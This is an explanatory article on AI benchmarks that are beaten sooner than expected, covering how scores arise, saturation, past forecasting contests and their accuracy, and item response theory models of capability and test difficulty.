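# AI benchmarks beaten sooner than expected: easy test or fast progress?

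## What does it mean for a benchmark to be beaten early?

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks, each called an item, may be exam questions, programming jobs, mathematical problems or puzzles in a small simulated world. Developers often run benchmarks while building a model. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the criticisms of such tests, people use them to compare models, track progress and find weaknesses. People outside the laboratories read the scores as a record of how fast AI is advancing.

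AI systems often reach a high score on a benchmark sooner than the people who built it expected. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch AI, a research organisation that builds and runs benchmarks, described on its podcast how this happened with his benchmark, MirrorCode. In MirrorCode, an AI system has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and visible behaviour, without the source code. Adamczewski had pictured "a really hard benchmark", but before he released it, AI systems could already do many of the tasks he had written first. The tasks may have been easier than he believed, AI may have improved faster than he believed, or both. The answer matters to anyone who plans around AI progress, because faster progress is a reason to expect other advances sooner too, while a misjudged test calls for a better test.

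### How a score comes about

A benchmark might consist of 200 multiple-choice questions on contract law, with four options each. To score a model, an evaluator sends it each question in a prompt, extracts the chosen letter from the reply and compares it with the answer key. The score is the share of questions the model got right. Other tasks need more elaborate marking. An evaluator may run the model's code against a suite of tests, have a second language model grade the answers, or pay people to grade them.

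Even the simple version leaves the evaluator many choices. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes them for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option science questions. The common evaluation programs all word the prompt differently and set different defaults for temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. When Epoch varied both for one model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that was not statistically significant because the test is small. A score *s* on *n* items has a standard error of roughly √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), which is three percentage points for 77% on 198 items, so two runs can easily differ by six points by chance.

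Larger differences come from the harness, the software around a model during a test, including its tools, memory, prompts and spending limit (often called a scaffold). On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, Epoch AI found that changing only the harness shifted scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. The company that hosts a model can also affect its score, since some hosts cut answers short or return errors, which an evaluator may mark as wrong. Sometimes the set of problems differs too. Because of infrastructure trouble, OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems.

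A score therefore describes a model tested with a particular procedure. People usually want to know the model's capability, or underlying ability, which they can't observe directly and have to infer from scores.

### Floor, ceiling, headroom and the human baseline

A model that knows no contract law would get about 25% on the invented test by guessing, and that score is the test's floor. The ceiling is the highest achievable score, which is often below 100% because answer keys contain mistakes. If 12 of the 200 recorded answers are wrong, a lawyer who answered every question correctly would score 94%.

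Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, announced a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems. They asked for answers that are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so that a guess would succeed less than 1% of the time. Guessing alone would therefore score near zero. They also reported that second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20. If every such error had made the recorded answer wrong and nobody had corrected it, a perfect solver would have scored about 95%.

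Headroom is the distance between the best current score and the ceiling. FrontierMath had almost full headroom at launch, since no model its builders tested solved more than 2% of the problems. By contrast, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calls a benchmark dead if the top model already scores 80% on the day the benchmark launches.

Scores tend to rise from floor to ceiling along an S-shaped curve as capability increases, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a system would solve half of it, and the slope is how sharply the score climbs around that point. Similarly, a single item's difficulty is the capability at which a system would solve it half the time.

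A human baseline is the score or working time of people who do the same tasks, and it depends heavily on who those people are. Suppose law students average 55% on the contract-law test and practising commercial lawyers average 72%. A model that scores 65% has beaten the students' baseline but not the lawyers'. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, therefore asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, their working conditions and how their test differed from the model's.

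Some human baselines use time or efficiency instead of scores. For a collection of unsolved research problems, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page lists each contributor's guess at how long the mathematician best placed to solve their problem would need to work full time for a 50% chance of success. The guesses range from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, compares AI with humans partly on how efficiently they use actions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of levels, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

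### Three events under one name

When people say that AI has "beaten" a benchmark, they may mean that a model has passed the human baseline, that its score is close to 100%, or that the test no longer separates the best models. These can happen years apart, and some may never happen.

Suppose one model scores 75% on the contract-law test in 2026, overtaking the commercial lawyers at 72%. Its nearest rivals are at 60% and 48%, so the test still ranks the models clearly, and the leader is 19 points below the ceiling of 94%. A year later, the five best models all score between 90% and 92%. With 200 items, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about three points, so a two-point gap is no evidence that one model is better. The test no longer separates the leaders, although none of them is at 100%. None should reach it, and even 99% would be suspicious, because a model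 can match that many wrong entries in the answer key only by making the same mistakes or by having seen the key.

The last of these conditions, in which a benchmark's scores no longer distinguish the best systems, is called saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study of 60 benchmarks, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) also require the top scores to be close to the ceiling. If the five best models all scored between 30% and 32%, they would call this stagnation, which a better model could end at any time. They also distinguish saturation from human-level performance, since models that have all passed the human baseline may still differ measurably.

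Near the ceiling, a score also becomes a poor guide to how capable a model is. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score per model that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. In the essay's example, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would fix a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% would leave an uncertainty of about 4 points. The essay warns that these figures rest on a simplified model that fits worst at the two ends of the curve, but scores clearly become less informative near the ceiling, because the few remaining items carry very little information about how much stronger the model has become.

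### Early compared with what?

A benchmark is beaten early when AI reaches a stated score before the date its designers or forecasters predicted. This definition is hard to apply because designers seldom give both a score and a date.

The clearest expectation is a numerical forecast, such as "There is a 70% chance that the best score on this benchmark will be below 40% on 30 June 2027." It gives a score, a date and a degree of confidence, so anyone can check it afterwards. A good forecast also specifies the version of the test and the harness, because the choice of harness can change whether the forecast was right. Live Science reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a special harness and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral one. A prediction that the best model would stay below 70% would have been badly wrong on the first figure and right on the second. The degree of confidence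 also matters, because events that a careful forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. A single such event is only mild evidence that the forecaster misjudged anything.

Public remarks are vaguer. The paper that introduced *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a broad set of expert-level academic questions, comes closer to a forecast than most, calling it "plausible" that models could score above 50% by the end of 2025. If a model had done so in the summer of 2025, it would have been fair to call the result early. But "plausible" could mean a probability of 20% or 80%, so a reader cannot tell how surprised the designers would have been.

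Remarks about how hard the problems are for people are even less of a forecast. When Besiroglu and colleagues showed FrontierMath problems to the mathematician Terence Tao, he said that in the near term, short of having a real expert in the field, the way to solve them was to use a semi-expert such as a graduate student, perhaps paired with a modern AI and algebra software. The mathematician Timothy Gowers said he had no idea how to solve the ones he saw. As quoted in the announcement, neither gave a year or a score, so a prediction such as "AI will not do this before 2030" would be the reader's own inference.

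The third sort of expectation has to be inferred from the effort put into a test. If a team spends millions of dollars and half a year on a test, it presumably hopes to use it for longer than a few months. Many experts reviewed each question in GPQA, the larger set from which GPQA Diamond comes, and Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, reckons that it lasted about two years, from the end of 2023 to the winter of 2025. But effort is the weakest evidence of what anyone expected, because builders may knowingly fund a short-lived test if what they learn is worth the money. Adamczewski says that he cares less about whether AI saturates MirrorCode by a certain date than about finding out what AI can do. He never promised that his benchmark would last for any particular time, so its quick saturation would not contradict him.

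### Why a score can arrive ahead of time

Suppose the contract-law test's designers predicted that AI would reach 80% in 2030, and a model reaches it in 2027. Each of the following would explain the early result.

- The authors overrated the difficulty. Their lawyers struggled because the questions turn on hundreds of half-remembered clauses, and recall of that sort gives a language model little trouble.
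- Capability grew faster than they expected. A new training method made models better at law, medicine and physics alike within a single year.
- Contamination or a shortcut raised the score. Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data: a student had posted the answer key online. A shortcut is a way to raise the score without the ability that the test is meant to measure: the longest of the four options was usually the right one.
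- The harness or the spending limit changed. The authors had assumed one answer from memory, and the 2027 run allowed a search of case law and $50 of computation per question.
- The forecast was careless. Nobody had checked that the best model already scored 74% in the week they wrote it.

Overrated difficulty and shortcuts both make a test easier than it looked, but a shortcut lets a model get the answer without doing the task the question was meant to test. A model that answers a contract law question by picking the longest option, rather than by recalling the right clause, has taken a shortcut. Faster growth in capability is also ambiguous, because "faster" may mean faster than before or only faster than forecast. If models improved in 2026 at the same pace as in 2024, but forecasters had expected a slowdown, the results would be surprising without showing that progress had sped up.

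MirrorCode shows how several causes can combine. One cause suggested on the podcast is better capability, as coding agents had recently started to work well on tasks that benchmark builders had thought hard. The task may also have been easier than its length suggested, because the AI system knows exactly what the program must do and can keep working by checking its output against the original. Spending was another factor, as the longest runs used hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) or even a billion. Finally, the estimate of the task's difficulty was uncertain. Adamczewski guessed that one of the solved tasks would take an engineer several weeks, but he called this estimate "extremely speculative".

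When a benchmark is beaten early, an easy test and fast progress usually each explain part of the result. Suppose the contract-law test's authors had expected a score of 50% by the end of 2027, and the best model scored 80%, 30 points higher. An evaluator reruns the model without the case-law search and the extra computation, and it scores 72%. She then finds that 30 of the 200 answers had leaked into the training data and that the model got all 30 right. On the other 170 questions it scores 67%. The search and extra computation seem to account for 8 of the 30 points, and contamination for 5. If she had removed the leaked questions first, the same data would have attributed about 4 points to contamination and about 9 to the search and computation, assuming the model got the leaked questions right in both runs. These estimates are rough even when the experiments are clean.

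Causes can also offset each other. If a host cuts answers short, that may hide part of the gain from a leaked answer key. A benchmark may be beaten exactly when predicted because its designers overestimated both its difficulty and the pace of AI. In the contract-law case, the evaluator still has 17 points to explain, and neither of her reruns can show how much of that gap came from a test that was easier than its designers thought, models that improved faster than they thought, or a forecast that gave too little weight to what was already known.

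## How well have people predicted benchmark scores?

Since 2019, several groups have collected forecasts of benchmark scores with dates and probabilities, so the forecasts can be checked against the results. In 2021 and 2022, forecasters badly underestimated how fast scores on language-model benchmarks would rise. Forecasts for 2023 and 2025 came much closer, and some were too high.

### MATH and MMLU, 2021–2022

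In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning at Berkeley, and his research group opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. They asked entrants to predict the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. The prizes for each benchmark totaled $5,000, spread over the four years.

One of the four, MATH, consists of problems from contests for the best American high-school students. The model has to produce the answer itself rather than choose from options. The benchmark's creators gave the problems to computer science undergraduates, who scored between 40% and 90%. MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two benchmarks tested recognition of images altered to fool a classifier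 (adversarial CIFAR-10) and of actions in short videos (Something Something v2).

The forecasters gave a probability distribution over possible scores as well as a best guess. Platforms that pay forecasters typically use a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people do best on average by reporting what they really believe. A common one is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to an event and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event's true probability is *q*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

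The best model scored 6.9% on MATH when the contest opened. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI. The best model actually scored 50.3%. On MMLU they expected a rise from 44% to about 57%, but the best model reached 68%, a score they had also thought very unlikely. Progress was somewhat faster than they had predicted on the video benchmark and somewhat slower on the altered images.

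The forecasters also predicted a MATH score of just over 50% for mid-2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. A model reached about that score in mid-2022, three years early.

However, the timing of the result exaggerates the forecasters' error. The 50.3% score came out on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts fell due. If it had come out a day later, the record on the due date would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. The forecasters would have been wrong a year later instead, but a contest that checks scores once a year can make the same sudden jump look like a huge error or none, depending on its date.

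### What produced the jump on MATH

The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model. Its developers trained it further on about 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, prompted it to write out its working step by step (chain-of-thought prompting), and took the most common answer from many attempts at each problem.

The MATH paper compared models of different sizes and found that accuracy was "increasing very slowly with model size". It said that if that trend continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models. Planned Obsolescence interprets this as a hint that high scores were some way off.

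Taken literally, their statement was correct. They had estimated how much scores would rise with model size if developers kept training and prompting models in the same way, and Minerva's developers changed both. The mistake was to assume that such changes would take years. There was little evidence for that assumption, because hardly anyone had tried the benchmark by mid-2021. The published results came from a version of GPT-2 trained on math problems and from GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt. Neither combined step-by-step working with a vote over many answers.

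Few methods had been tried and scores had jumped on an earlier benchmark, so a careful forecaster had reason to spread probability over a wide range of scores. On LAMBADA, a test in which a model has to supply the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced the test.

Minerva was trained for mathematics, so its score is weaker evidence of progress in AI generally than the size of the jump suggests. The 11-point surprise on MMLU is smaller but probably better evidence, since the test covers so many subjects that training for one of them does little to raise the overall score.

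### Surprising progress or bad forecasters?

After the first results, Steinhardt discussed this question in a talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022). The Hypermind forecasters may not have tried very hard, or the platform may have hindered them. Its interface limited how widely they could spread their probabilities, which would make anyone look overconfident.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a good general record, also published predictions, and the MATH result was even further outside his distribution than outside Hypermind's. Lifland later agreed that his forecast had been poor. He thought there was a 40% chance that a better interface would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. On MATH, he was about 90% sure that even with a better interface, the result would have been above his 95th percentile, the value he thought the score had only a 5% chance of exceeding.

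The other forecast came from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. Steinhardt had paid them about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, using software that let them enter any probability distribution. They gave roughly a 25% chance to a score above 50.3% by 2026, and the best model reached that score in 2022.

AI researchers would probably have done no better. Steinhardt had thought Hypermind's forecasts for MATH were too aggressive, and he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because its problems were far beyond what machine learning could do.

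Steinhardt concluded that the progress really was surprising. Well-paid specialists with better software made the same mistake, so laziness and a clumsy interface can't be the whole explanation. But someone might still have done better with what was known in 2021. Lifland, Samotsvety and the forecasters could all have given too little weight to how suddenly scores had risen on earlier benchmarks.

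### Closer forecasts for 2023

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for 30 June 2023. By that date the best eligible scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score, and the MMLU score fell at the 66th. Both were well within the range he expected. A well-calibrated forecaster's results should be spread evenly over the percentiles in the long run, but Steinhardt pointed out that two results are very few to judge by.

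The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did about as well or slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH roughly right but missed MMLU badly again. In the summer of 2022, their median forecast for MMLU a year later was 72.5%. Steinhardt objected at the time that combining two existing models would already give about 74%.

Steinhardt also checked the reasoning behind his MATH forecast. He had listed the likely sources of improvement, and most of them appeared. He had forgotten that the next models would be trained on more data as well as being larger. The new record-holder also used much less mathematical text than Minerva had, a possibility he hadn't considered.

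The MATH question also excluded calculators, because many contest problems become easy if a program can try a thousand possibilities. Shortly after the deadline, a paper reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% when it could run code, well above the 69.6% that counted.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It brought together 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. From June to October, they made forecasts, exchanged arguments and could revise their predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

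Four of those questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* show how far both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts. The last row concerns AI's gold-medal performance in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

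| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each row is weak evidence by itself, but progress was faster than predicted in all four, which is stronger evidence. The four results are closely related, though, because a general improvement in language models would raise all the scores together, so they count as fewer than four independent tests.

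In the first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024, although Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time they were forecasting. Some may not have had time to take that result into account. They had raised their forecasts a great deal by the final stage, when the experts' median for 2024 was 80%. Part of their early error was therefore failing to predict, or even notice, progress that was already happening.

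Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* notes that the two groups were about equally accurate across all resolved questions.

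Individual participants also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. This suggests that a forecaster should start with the recent trend and depart from it only for a good reason. It isn't a reason to predict that benchmark scores will stand still, because the comparison covers every subject in the tournament, including many unlikely events that didn't happen and quantities that hardly moved.

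### The Metaculus tournament

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned an earlier and broader set of AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019. The set had 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023) checked the forecasts for those 69 for bias in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*.

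He calculated the percentile at which each result fell in the crowd's forecast distribution. If the forecasts are unbiased, the results should be spread evenly across the percentiles, but if they cluster near the top, the forecasts were too low.

Prieto found no overall bias across the 69 questions. When he divided them by type, he found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as technology companies' share prices, but this difference could easily have been due to chance.

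So the crowd didn't underestimate everything to do with AI, but Prieto doubted how much some of the other measures reflected AI progress. One tracked the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Another was the number of papers posted over six months, which may depend mainly on conference deadlines.

The forecasts were also rather poor. On average they were only a little better than spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range, and about 30% were worse than that. The record on MATH came out on the day of the deadline, but the biggest misses were not close calls caused by a last-minute paper.

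Surveys of AI researchers show a similar split between subjects. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, asked experts in 2016 and again in 2022 when AI would pass various milestones. Planned Obsolescence reports that the 2016 answers were reasonably calibrated overall, but that progress was slower than expected in games and robotics and faster in language and programming. In 2022 the experts thought AI was still years away from writing a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it a few months later.

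### The forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, an online publication about AI, began asking people for forecasts about 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of the 421 people who took part, most of whom had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Half of the participants expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so the group was far from typical of the public, or even of forecasters.

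They predicted what the best score on each of five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. Two of these, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, were mentioned earlier. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 0 is the starting code's performance and 1 is that of a reference solution by human experts. Cybench consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld consists of everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. The starting scores below include those of o3, a model OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

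| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were far better than those of 2021, and they were also well calibrated. Some participants gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and on average across the five benchmarks, about 81% of those ranges did.

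The accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. Forecasts made before o3's announcement had a median about 30% below the eventual result, while later ones were about 10% too high, so the errors partly cancelled in the overall median. The starting figure for o3 also came from OpenAI, and Epoch AI, whose measurements decided the final result, got only about 19% for that model. RE-Bench and OSWorld had complications too, because the RE-Bench result came from five of its seven tasks and OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks during the year.

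The largest error was on Cybench, where the best score was 20 points above the forecast. Epoch AI identified two likely causes from the explanations a few dozen participants gave for their forecasts. Some said the benchmark seemed very hard but didn't work out what the existing trend implied. Others expected companies not to publish high scores, because a model that does well at hacking competitions attracts scrutiny.

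The second reason is that participants were predicting the best published score, so they had to guess what companies would disclose as well as what their models could do. A participant could have judged the growth of AI's hacking ability correctly and still given a forecast that was much too low.

On SWE-bench Verified, participants instead predicted scores that were too high. They argued that its programming problems suited the new reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and that companies were competing to improve their scores on it. They also knew that scores tend to climb quickly in the middle of the S-curve. Many therefore predicted a score near 90%, roughly where they thought the benchmark would saturate. Their reasoning was sensible, and Epoch AI couldn't say with confidence why the best score was only 80.9%. The models it had tested had together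 solved 87% of the problems. Epoch AI doubted that flawed problems had held scores to about 80%, since other analyses found that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed.

The participants predicted revenue least accurately. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the result. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used a number for OpenAI from August 2024. The true figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew nearly fivefold. Even people who expected very fast progress and predicted the benchmark scores well underestimated this effect of AI on the wider world.

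### Did models pass 50% on Humanity's Last Exam in 2025?

In January 2025, the paper *Humanity's Last Exam* called it plausible that models would exceed 50% on its benchmark by the end of the year. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% at the time. A newer model, o3-mini, got 13.4% on the questions without images.

Those low scores resulted partly from the exam's design. Its developers tested each question on several leading models and rejected it if the models got it right. This lowers the first scores, so some of the later rise would come from testing models that weren't used to select the questions. The developers knew that benchmark scores often go from almost zero to almost perfect within a short time, and took this into account in their forecast.

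Whether models passed 50% in time depends on whether they may use tools such as web search and whether the questions with images count. In July 2025 xAI announced that Grok 4 Heavy had scored 50.7% with tools on the text-only questions. The same system scored 44.4% on the full exam, according to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, which lists scores reported by developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, announced on 11 December in *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), scored exactly 50.0% on the full exam with tools. That was three weeks before the deadline, but the score did not exceed the threshold.

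Zoom's own system, which combined several models, was the first on the list to exceed 50% on the full exam, scoring 53.0% on 29 December. Zoom reported this score itself and also compiles the list. Systems with web access may find copies of the questions online. The list marks developers that mention some filtering against this, including Zoom, but Zoom warns that a filter may miss things.

Without tools, models fell short of the forecast. R&D World reported that the highest published score without tools around the launch of GPT-5.2 was 41.0%, from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. This is the more natural comparison with the forecast, since models had no tools in the original tests. By 12 February 2026 the record was 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. The highest score on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* page is now 61.4%, from Claude Opus 5.5.

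The forecast of a calendar year was therefore about right for a system with tools and somewhat too short for a model without them. Neither result refutes the forecast, which was only that such a score was plausible. The sentence containing it is missing from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the version that the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors published in *Nature* in January 2026.

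Other people made numerical forecasts that were too high. In Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025), 14 forecasters gave a median of 64.6% for the best score on the full exam before 2026, and a 75% chance that it would be above 50.6%. Zoom's 53.0% is well below that median, and the best score without tools is more than 20 points below it. Fourteen forecasters is a small sample, but they plainly did not repeat the mistake of 2021.

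An Epoch AI writer also overestimated progress. In May 2025, he expected the FrontierMath score to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year. He later thought he had read too much into o3's sudden improvement. He had also reasoned that about three quarters of the problems were at graduate level or below, so a model that could handle graduate work might solve about 75%. But the problems models could solve didn't match those levels neatly.

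### A forecast for 2026

One projection for 2026, that AI systems would match superforecasters on ForecastBench, has probably come true already. ForecastBench is a benchmark on which AI systems and people predict future events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. Models had been improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate they would close the 0.020 gap in about 1.25 years. The institute projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

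In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap between the models and superforecasters had probably closed. This was a few months earlier than the central estimate but well within the interval. Extending a straight line through past scores had worked, at least over this short period.

The result is open to dispute, however, because some of the questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters are given the current market price with those questions. Dominus (2026) found that, after correcting for the number of comparisons, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten that price by 11 August. Of those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 had done worse than the price. The institute had pointed out that one AI system ranked above the superforecasters on the market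 questions, but a system could do well on them just by staying close to the price. This objection doesn't apply to the questions that come from other data.

### Have the early cases distorted the picture?

Benchmarks that last as long as expected don't make the news, so anyone who judges by famous examples will conclude that people always underestimate AI, even if forecasts are too high as often as they are too low. The forecasting contests are a better guide because their organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers.

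Steinhardt's contest and the AI Digest survey together cover nine benchmarks, each with a forecast made about a year ahead. Scores were above the forecast on five (MATH, MMLU, the video benchmark, Cybench and OSWorld), below the forecast on two (SWE-bench Verified and the altered images), and very close to it on two (RE-Bench and FrontierMath). Without the two close ones, forecasters underestimated five scores out of seven. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, five or more of the seven would be underestimates about 23% of the time.

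The sizes of the errors are stronger evidence. The MATH forecast was 38 points too low and the Cybench forecast 20 points too low, while the SWE-bench Verified forecast was 7 points too high. Prieto counted every benchmark question that had resolved and still found that forecasters had expected too little. Selection therefore can't account for all of the surprises, though their regularity is easy to overstate.

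A subtler kind of selection also affects the tournaments. The XPT asked in which year AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. If AI hadn't won by 2025, the question would still be open and wouldn't count in the forecasters' results. Excluding this question raises the average probability that superforecasters gave to the observed AI outcomes from 9.7% to 12.2%, and the experts' average from 24.6% to 30%. Both groups still underestimated progress, but by a little less.

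A record of forecasts about popular benchmarks may make AI progress look faster than it would if the record also included tests nobody was trying to beat. Organisers tend to ask about tests that researchers already follow, and companies put the most work into raising their scores on those tests. Several participants in the AI Digest survey used this reasoning when they predicted a high score on SWE-bench Verified.

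## Can scores alone separate an easy test from fast progress?

When AI reaches a score in half the time a benchmark's designers expected, the score alone can't show whether they overestimated the test's difficulty or underestimated how fast AI would improve. Examiners face a similar problem when a class does well, because the students may be unusually able or the test may have been easy. Their statistical methods show why a single test can't distinguish the two explanations and how a collection of tests can help.

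### The logistic model

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that examiners use to compare students who took different exams. Each student has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the two. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two standard versions. The simpler one gives each question only a difficulty, and the other adds a discrimination, which is how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger students.

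Researchers can use the same equation for a whole benchmark:

*s* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *s* is the expected score, *C* the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *a* its slope. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. As *C* rises from far below *D* to far above it, the score follows the S-curve described earlier.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* page for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) lists the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, for WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles), but a slope of 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At an ECI of 150, it should score 59% and 72%. Because the slopes differ, the same ten-point gain in ECI adds 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

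The equation gives scores from 0% to 100%, so it needs a small correction for a test with a floor above 0% or a ceiling below 100%. The contract-law test had a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 94%, so a model whose capability equalled the test's difficulty would score 59.5%, halfway between them. The examples below use tests that run from 0% to 100%.

### Why one benchmark can't settle the matter

The expected score depends only on the difference between capability (*C*) and difficulty (*D*). A model at 150 facing a test at 165 has the same expected score as a model at 160 facing a test at 175. Adding any constant *k* to both changes nothing, because (*C* + *k*) − (*D* + *k*) = *C* − *D*. If a model scores higher than the designers predicted, they know that *C* − *D* was larger than they thought, but not whether they underestimated the model or overestimated the test's difficulty.

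Suppose the designers of a new benchmark believe that its difficulty is 165, that the best model's capability is 150, and that capability grows by 10 points a year. They expect a score of 50% after 1.5 years, when capability should reach 165. Instead, a model reaches 50% after 0.75 years.

If capability grew by 20 points a year, it had reached 165 by the day AI beat the test, and the designers were right about the test's difficulty. If it grew by 10, as they believed, it had reached only 157.5, so the test's difficulty must be 157.5. Any other growth rate *g* also fits, with a difficulty of 150 + 0.75*g*. At 25 points a year, the difficulty would be 168.75, so the test would be harder than its designers thought even though AI beat it early.

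The score at launch might seem to help, since a harder test should start lower. But the designers of a new test seldom know its slope, and a different slope can hide the difference:

| Growth per year | Difficulty | Slope | Score at launch | Score after 0.75 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 165 | 0.3 | 1.1% | 50% |
| 15 | 161.25 | 0.4 | 1.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 157.5 | 0.6 | 1.1% | 50% |

The three cases also give the same score on every day in between. After *t* years, *a*(*C* − *D*) equals 6*t* − 4.5 in all of them, so testing every new model as it came out wouldn't tell them apart. The scores match because multiplying the slope by some number, and dividing every capability and difficulty by the same number, leaves all the scores unchanged. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out both ambiguities, the shift and the change of scale.

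The table also shows how even careful designers could get the difficulty wrong. With a launch score of 1.1% and an assumed slope of 0.3, they would calculate a difficulty of 165, but if the slope is really 0.4, the difficulty is 161.25.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Models that have taken several tests provide the missing information. Suppose tests A and B both have a slope of 0.1. Model X scores 50% on A and 27% on B, so B is 10 points harder than A. Model Y took only A and scored 73%, which puts it 10 points above X. Model Z took only B and scored 50%, which also puts it 10 points above X. Y and Z are therefore equally capable, but this comparison is possible only because X took both tests.

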